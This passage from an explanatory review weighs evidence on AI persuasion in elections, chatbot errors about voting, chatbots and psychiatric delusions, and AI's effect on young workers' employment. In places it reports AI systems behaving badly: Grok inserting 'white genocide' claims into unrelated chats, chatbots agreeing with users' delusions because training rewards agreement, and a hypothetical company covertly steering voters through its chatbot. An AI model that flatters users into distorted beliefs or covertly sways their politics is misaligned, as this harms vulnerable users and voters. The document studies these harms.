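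The inference is weaker where the persuader can start the conversation, as a campaign, charity or fraudster can. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This comes close to contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests, but fraudsters could use the same skill.

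The main objection to the reassuring result, which Velez and colleagues accept, is that a tiny shift across many people could still decide an election. Suppose 4 million people vote in a state, 1 million of them use one company's chatbot, and half of those already support the company's preferred candidate. If hidden arguments won over 1 percent of the other 500,000, the candidate would gain 5,000 votes. If all those votes came from the opponent, the margin would change by 10,000 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point, and a few races are that close.

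The calculation's assumptions favor the persuader. It takes a shift that may really be zero, on an issue chosen because it is easy to influence, and applies it to a choice between candidates, which is much harder to influence. A company would also have to argue with a million people without being noticed. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. Subtler steering would be harder to see in a single chat, but outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to lean one way.

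### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline can also keep someone from voting. It is unclear how many people face that risk. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five had used AI to look up election information, though respondents may have counted AI tools other than chatbots. Most political questions people ask chatbots are about facts, such as the date of the election, rather than whom to support.

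The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services during the 2026 midterms, using questions from Google's list of popular searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner 2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of the answers on how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Researchers got no usable answer 32 percent of the time when they asked in Spanish, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

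According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

A chatbot that answers from its training data has no information about deadlines that changed afterwards, which may explain many of the outdated answers. Anthropic says Claude can find current information when web search is on, and that the company tested whether Claude would search by asking it more than 600 questions about the midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with the organisation Democracy Works to show reliable voting information in ChatGPT.

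Other tests produced quite different error rates, largely because they measured different things. Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked basic answers about when, where and how to vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, also counted incomplete answers. The company Forum AI asked about elections more broadly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

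| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greene, described by Bode and Groome | Inaccurate on time, place, method or eligibility | 5–8% |
| Gardner | Inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Forum AI, described by Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. They failed to name the right congressional district 48 percent of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

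Between 80 and 400 of every 1,000 adults used AI for election information, depending on the survey. If each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead, between 5 and 24 people would get such an answer. Some of them would check it or already know better. None of these tests followed voters to see whether anyone missed an election, or compared the chatbots with what the same people would have found elsewhere. Older sources also give out false information. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated its polls. Its numbers had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races and in the averages of several human-run polling sites, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026).

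Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults the same information, presented either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results. People trusted it less when they thought it came from AI. Adding links to sources raised their trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

That matters because AI search tools have often cited sources incorrectly. In a test by Columbia University's Tow Center, ChatGPT's search tool was confidently wrong about the source of a quotation in 146 of 200 attempts, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). That was an early version, and today's tools are probably better at finding a real page, but a real page can still contain errors. Many errors in the Post's voter guides came from websites that had false information and seemed to be partly AI-made.

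### Chatbots and delusions

Hackenburg's chatbots argued with people, but psychiatrists worry more about chatbots that agree with their users. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. Someone who comes to believe that a neighbour is spying on them can talk to a chatbot all night, and it may treat the idea as reasonable. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised this possibility in 2023. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen 12 patients in hospital that year whose break with reality involved a chatbot.

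Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. But the records can't show whether the chatbot made a patient worse or whether the patient was already ill and talked to it about an existing delusion.

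OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a group of 800 million would be expected to include more than 2.5 million people with that illness alone. OpenAI counted people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, and most or all of them might have been ill without it.

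Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed an elaborate theory that nobody could check. This figure reflects the chatbot's behaviour more directly than OpenAI's does. But it is a rate per conversation, not per person, and the researchers did not learn what most users went on to believe or do. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential higher than average, so a company that trains its models on ratings could make the problem worse.

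To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers could compare past chatbot use between people who have just had a first psychotic episode and similar people who have not. Companies could learn more from their own records, because they often give different users different versions of a model. They could check whether signs of delusion become more common among users who happened to get the more agreeable version.

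## Whether AI has reduced employment

The US unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November 2026. It has been below 5 percent since September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The rate would probably have risen if AI had already put millions of Americans out of work. Hiring looks weaker, though. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can fall even when employers cut jobs, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

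National totals can hide losses in a small group, so researchers have focused on young workers in office jobs exposed to AI, the group Amodei and others expected it to hurt first.

### Payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the study that started much of the current debate, uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then measured how employment in each group changed after November 2022. They summarise the results as six facts.

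They found no widespread job loss across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both figures probably overstate job growth in the wider economy, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, and those firms grew faster than the national average. Employment in highly exposed occupations seems to have stopped growing. It was 0.2 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier on the dashboard that Stanford and ADP update every month, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*.

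Young workers have fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Exposed jobs therefore stand 19 percent below the level they would have reached had they kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The exposed occupations held about 57 percent of this age group's jobs at the start, so for every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, the changes work out roughly as follows:

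| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

About 6 of the 12 jobs missing from the top row disappeared, and the other 6 were never added. Some young people who would have held exposed jobs are probably among the 4 extra workers in less exposed ones. Young people's total employment fell by only about 2 percent, but every older age group gained jobs over the same period.

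The gap has widened since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. A wave of layoffs in exposed occupations would have made departures more common there. An age group can shrink quickly without layoffs because its members keep aging out of it. If 25 of a firm's 100 workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 in a year and the firm hires 22 replacements, the group shrinks by 3 percent although nobody has lost a job.

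Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests to work through it with the user. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the use of AI to do tasks had about 10 percent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 percent lower among those aged 26 to 30, and little or no difference among older workers. Occupations with more collaborative use showed no such decline among young workers, and had slightly faster employment growth among people in their forties. A general slump in office work is hard to reconcile with these differences by age. But the measure comes from one company's users, who may not use AI as other workers do.

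Base salaries grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime and share awards, which are largest in some of the most exposed professions, so employers may have cut these without the researchers detecting it.

Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's because women work in more exposed occupations at every age. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where people use it least. This is consistent with AI having caused the decline, but states that took up AI early probably also have many technology firms, which had their own reasons to hire less.

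### How the payroll estimate changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, estimated a 13 percent decline. A later version estimated 16 percent and the current one reports 19 percent, but the last figure was calculated differently. The first two came from a statistical model that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to remove anything that affected a whole firm equally. The 19 percent comes from comparing growth rates directly. By that measure the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in 11 months.

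The within-firm model has produced weaker results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. Under their original sample rules, the new data show an estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations that is less than half its former size and could be due to chance. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth is slightly larger than before and still statistically significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines in both groups are statistically significant. Young workers have lost ground inside firms in most versions of the analysis, but the size of the loss depends on choices about which reasonable researchers could disagree.

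Some of the 19 percent may also be peculiar to ADP's clients, which tend to be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. In ADP's records, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey the gap was only 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They disagreed most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did slightly worse than others in ADP's records and much better in the survey. Revisions to how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the disagreement.

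The gap is therefore well supported for the offices where people most expect AI to matter, but uncertain for the whole economy. The estimate also halves after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, which is one of several rival explanations. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

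### The government's household survey

The Current Population Survey, from which the government calculates the unemployment rate, covers people at firms of every size as well as people without work. Its weakness is that some groups are very small once researchers divide the sample by age and occupation.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the survey to track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should be shrinking as a share of the total. The lab's researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before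 AI was widespread. The conclusion was much the same in the June 2026 update. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that AI use had no connection with changes in employment or unemployment, and that the mix was changing much as it did when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though somewhat faster in the early months.

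This result is compatible with the payroll findings. If an insurer fills a vacancy with an experienced 35-year-old instead of a 23-year-old graduate, the occupational mix stays the same, even though a young person has missed out on a job. To see that kind of change, researchers have to compare age groups within each occupation.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used survey data up to June 2026. They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 steps and had three AI models rate how much of each step AI could do at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with models that reason at length, and with AI agents. They then compared how employment changed between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose exposure to AI had risen by different amounts, adjusting for the age, sex, race, education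 and region of each occupation's workers.

Total employment and unemployment did not differ clearly between these occupations. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of additional exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between the average office job and the average computer job. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 showed a fall of only 3 to 5 percent, so the decline appears to have grown, as it did in the payroll records. A separate calculation using every quarter since 2023 showed a fall of about 5 percent. The same method showed no such pattern for 2017–2022.

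Most of the decline was among young people without a college degree, and in office support and customer service. Software developers and other technical workers, who get most of the attention, accounted for little of it. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same exposed occupations, so the workforce in those occupations became older and better educated. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, the share of full-time workers under 30 fell by about 1.6 percentage points and the share with a degree rose by about 1.8 points.

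The payroll study has a similar result, though it is not the headline finding. Among occupations that employ few graduates, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed grew, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Among occupations that employ mostly graduates, young people's employment declined overall and differed much less by exposure. Both studies suggest that a 22-year-old looking for work in a call centre has at least as much reason for concern as a computer science graduate.

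Dominski and colleagues found no increase in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. However, this measure misses people who never get a first job in those occupations, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

The unemployment rate of recent graduates gives a clearer picture of new entrants. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using Current Population Survey data for June, July and August on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so comparing the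 summer with the preceding spring would have made a normal seasonal rise look like a worsening job market.

Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with previous summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Because the official rate leaves out people who want work but haven't searched recently, Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that includes them. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not show a statistically significant increase in 2026 either.

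If Dominski and colleagues are right that AI has hurt young people without degrees most, the comparison between that group and young graduates is unreliable, because graduates would look fine beside them even if AI had hurt both groups. The comparisons with older graduates and with earlier summers do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Unemployment can also be low while fewer graduates work in the jobs they trained for, because a graduate who wanted to be a research analyst and works in a café counts as employed. Orr and colleagues (2026, cited by Dominski and colleagues) used administrative records on recent graduates and found a decline in exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a surge of jobless graduates by August 2026, but weaker evidence that graduates' careers are starting as they used to.

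### Hiring inside firms and industries

Payroll records and household surveys rarely show which employers use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall was mostly due to adopters hiring fewer juniors, and it was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

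This comes closer to observing AI at work than an exposure score does, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. The same plan may lead a company to hire an AI specialist and to run with fewer, more senior people. Online profiles and job advertisements are also less reliable than payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may lead employers to post more vacancies they have little intention of filling.

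In a US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government records instead of advertisements. The records count hires by age, industry and state, so Tucker could compare, for example, the hiring of young people in Ohio's finance industry and in its restaurants. Early-career hiring fell in the industries more exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, however, some of the decline may have begun earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

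The records don't list workers' occupations, which is a serious limitation. A hospital's billing clerks and nurses are both counted under health care, although AI can do far more of the clerks' work. A study by industry averages the effect on clerks with the lack of effect on nurses, so it will tend to find smaller differences than a study by occupation.

Johnston and Makridis (2026) found an apparently opposite result in American data through 2024, with sectors more exposed to AI gaining employment. But a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners, and the payroll study found that combination in the most exposed occupations as a whole. Johnston and Makridis's data also end before most of the recent widening in the gap among young workers.

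Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues (2026), which found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers exposed to AI were losing their jobs at higher rates. The pattern of reduced hiring but unchanged layoffs may therefore not hold everywhere, or may be changing.

### Denmark, Britain and the other Nordic countries

If generative AI alone explained the American figures, other rich countries with the same chatbots should have similar ones, and some do. SIEPR notes that researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. One British study, Klein Teeselink (2025), used résumés and job advertisements and found sizeable declines. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a decline that began earlier that year must have had another cause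 at first.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI, even though most employers encouraged their use. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024, asked whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

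The Danish study has an advantage over most American ones because the researchers knew who used AI. But it surveyed people who already had jobs, so it can't measure how many applicants firms turned away. The surveys also took place before AI agents were widely used, and the American gap has widened since then.

Dominski and colleagues cite three Nordic studies from 2026 (by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, by Facius and Iacono, and by Hernæs and Kostøl) that found little effect of AI on young workers. The studies used administrative data, the kind of complete official records that American researchers lack. Their findings make it less likely that AI reduces entry-level hiring wherever it is adopted, though Nordic employers may also have been slower to reorganise work around it. The weakness in American entry-level hiring may be partly due to something specific to the United States, or AI may affect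 hiring differently across countries.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* made a larger estimate: the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, produced it with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

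Projecting a trend forward is sensitive to small changes in the assumed growth rate. Assuming that white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend in the seven years after 2019 would lower the expected number of jobs today by nearly half a million and the number of missing jobs by about a third. The result also depends on the starting year, because 2005 to 2019 includes a deep recession and a long recovery.

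White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs, or about 2 percent, from its level in April 2023, a figure that does not depend on any trend. Employment in all other occupations grew by 4.4 million in that time. The fall seems to conflict with the payroll study, in which even the most exposed occupations grew. Part of the explanation is that the payroll sample leaves out firms that closed and includes few small ones. White-collar jobs and exposed jobs also only partly overlap. A manager may have a white-collar job with low exposure, and a shop's order clerk may have an exposed job that is not white-collar.

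The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which agrees with the payroll evidence. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 40 of every 100 advertisements, a fall of that size would leave between 37 and 39. This is a modest change next to the headline figure of 1.5 million, which suggests that a shortage of entry-level openings can account for only some of the missing jobs.

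The researchers also don't attribute the whole shortfall to AI, and mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The 1.5 million is best read as the size of the whole white-collar slowdown, and AI's share of it is unknown.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71 percent from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That source also gives the AI total for 2026, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) has the figure for the year before:

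| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Total job cuts fell by 41 percent, while cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 percent. Government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025, accounted for more than half of the overall fall, but excluding it from both years would make little difference to the rise in the share attributed to AI.

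Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, sees a change in which companies cite AI. Inland News Today reports that in November they included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies, and that they tied the cuts to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Much of that reduction is years away, and the automation may include factory robots as well as generative AI. A single announcement of this size can also dominate a month's total. AI-related cuts rose sixteenfold between October and November, a much larger change than any in AI's abilities over those four weeks. Alexis (2026), in *AI-related job cuts resurge in November*, describes the three months before the increase as relatively quiet.

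An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real reason. Telling investors that the company is adopting AI sounds better than admitting that it hired too many people or that sales are falling. Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it could not do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies and so has an interest in saying this, but firms do have the incentive he describes. The trade press has also grown doubtful, as in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*.

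The categories also overlap. Employers gave "restructuring" as the reason for 20,217 cuts in November 2025, more than any other reason that month, and a company that reorganises around AI could fairly cite either restructuring or AI. One way to check a claim is to ask which of the employees' tasks the software now does. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast similarly advise that a company's plan must name the work that AI changes.

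Some of these problems could lead the count to understate AI's role. Some employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, and very few employers ticked the automation box on New York State's layoff notices. More importantly, the count can't include reduced hiring, which is how most researchers think AI is affecting employment.

Even taken at face value, the 142,393 cuts come to only about 13,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The attributions are better evidence of employers in which industries now talk about replacing staff with AI than of how many people it has replaced.

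### The findings by study

| Study | Data and period | Result | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, 2021 to June 2026 | No widespread loss; a 19% gap among young workers, mainly from less hiring | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs |
| Yale Budget Lab | US household survey, to June 2026 | No link between AI use and employment or unemployment | No group identified |
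| Dominski and colleagues | US household survey, 2023 to June 2026 | 8% fewer workers under 30 per standard deviation of exposure; no overall loss | Mostly young people without degrees, in office and customer service jobs |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey, summer 2026 and earlier summers | No significant rise in unemployment | Recent graduates show no effect |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US résumés and job advertisements, 2015–2025 | Junior employment fell at firms adopting AI | Junior staff |
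| Tucker | US government hiring records, before and after ChatGPT | Less early-career hiring in exposed industries; part of the fall may be older | Young recruits |
| Johnston and Makridis | US sectors, to 2024 | More employment in exposed sectors | No losing group identified |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, surveys in 2023 and 2024 | No significant effect on pay or hours | Workers in 11 exposed occupations show no effect |
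| Klein Teeselink | UK résumés and job advertisements | Sizeable declines in exposed jobs | Young workers |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | US white-collar jobs against the 2005–2019 trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs than expected, AI's share unknown | White-collar applicants, especially beginners |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | US announcements, January to November 2026 | 142,393 cuts attributed to AI | Staff at technology firms, and lately at consumer goods makers and insurers |

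## Other causes, and what a finding of no effect can rule out

Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind since late 2022. Most of those jobs are office jobs, many suit remote work, and they employ more graduates than other jobs do. Any of these differences could also explain the gap. Studies that found no effect on employment could have missed a real loss if their data were coarse.

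Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rivals in their payroll records. They compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones that resemble them in some other respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. If that feature explains the gap, the gap should shrink. The table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind the least exposed fifth among workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026:

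| Adjusted for | Gap, firms in the records since 2018 | Gap, firms in the records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Only adjusting for education shrinks the gap much. Of the four figures in the bottom two rows, 9.1 is on the edge of statistical significance and the other three could be due to chance. The small effect of the other adjustments is weak evidence against those causes if they were measured poorly.

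### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these increases explain the slump better than AI does. They found that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth.

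Companies also had little time to replace workers with AI before much of the decline happened. Almost half of the employment decline that the payroll study first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

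A hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young even when employers treat every age alike. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year but lay nobody off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, from 4,000 to 3,000, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 5,000, because 25-year-olds replace those who turn 31. This doesn't explain why hiring slowed more in occupations exposed to AI, but interest rates might.

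Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI and benefits if people blame something else. Their dates are still hard to dismiss, and the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have partly accepted the point. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they reported that the gap became statistically significant only in 2024 once they removed shocks that hit a whole firm, and they attributed the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. A start in 2024 fits the time companies needed to adopt the technology, but that date comes from the within-firm model, whose results have since proved sensitive to small changes in method.

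They did not accept that interest rates explain the whole gap. By the best available measure, the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. It also doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

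Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) estimates that changes in monetary policy up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025. Tucker found no evidence that these changes explain the sharp drop in hiring around ChatGPT's release. That drop also came too early for most firms to have reorganised around AI, so its cause remains unclear.

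A general shortage of openings could hurt beginners even without further rate rises. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers can't get in. But the bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in its own district, which includes Arkansas and most of Missouri, to AI-related changes in the demand for labour.

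### The pandemic boom, taxes and offshoring

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, partly because office staff could keep working when restaurants and shops closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining drop of about 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

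If employers had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped near the old level. It might overshoot for a while, because a firm that hired too many 22-year-olds in 2021 now has plenty of 27-year-olds and needs fewer beginners. But a temporary overshoot fits less well with a gap that was still growing in mid-2026. Still, the early swings show that exposed and unexposed jobs were not moving together before ChatGPT, which is one reason the Stanford researchers don't call their gap causal.

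Over-hiring was most notorious in technology. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that high-tech industries employ only about 5.6 percent of American workers and a tenth of those with degrees. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

The same test applies to a change in tax law. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers had previously owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule it could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first year, so it owed tax on the other $900,000, which it had already spent. This gave firms a reason to hire fewer programmers but not fewer receptionists, and the shortfall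 among exposed young workers remains when programmers are excluded. It also grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year after Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

Nobody in this debate has measured offshoring directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasoned that jobs people can't do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist, are also hard to move abroad, and found that exposed young workers lost ground in such jobs too. However, the classification they used also counts bookkeeping clerks as unable to work from home, and companies have sent bookkeeping abroad for years. The test makes it unlikely that offshoring explains the whole loss, but it can't show how much it explains.

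### Remote work

Beginners need supervision, which takes more effort when done remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work has therefore made juniors less attractive to hire, and that researchers have mistaken this for an effect of AI. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both remote work and AI exposure, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across all occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

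Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In separate analyses of AI exposure and suitability for remote work, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they put both measures into one model, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

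In their example, remote work has shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from a junior to a senior, compared with hires of construction carpenters. They also found that employers that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar employers.

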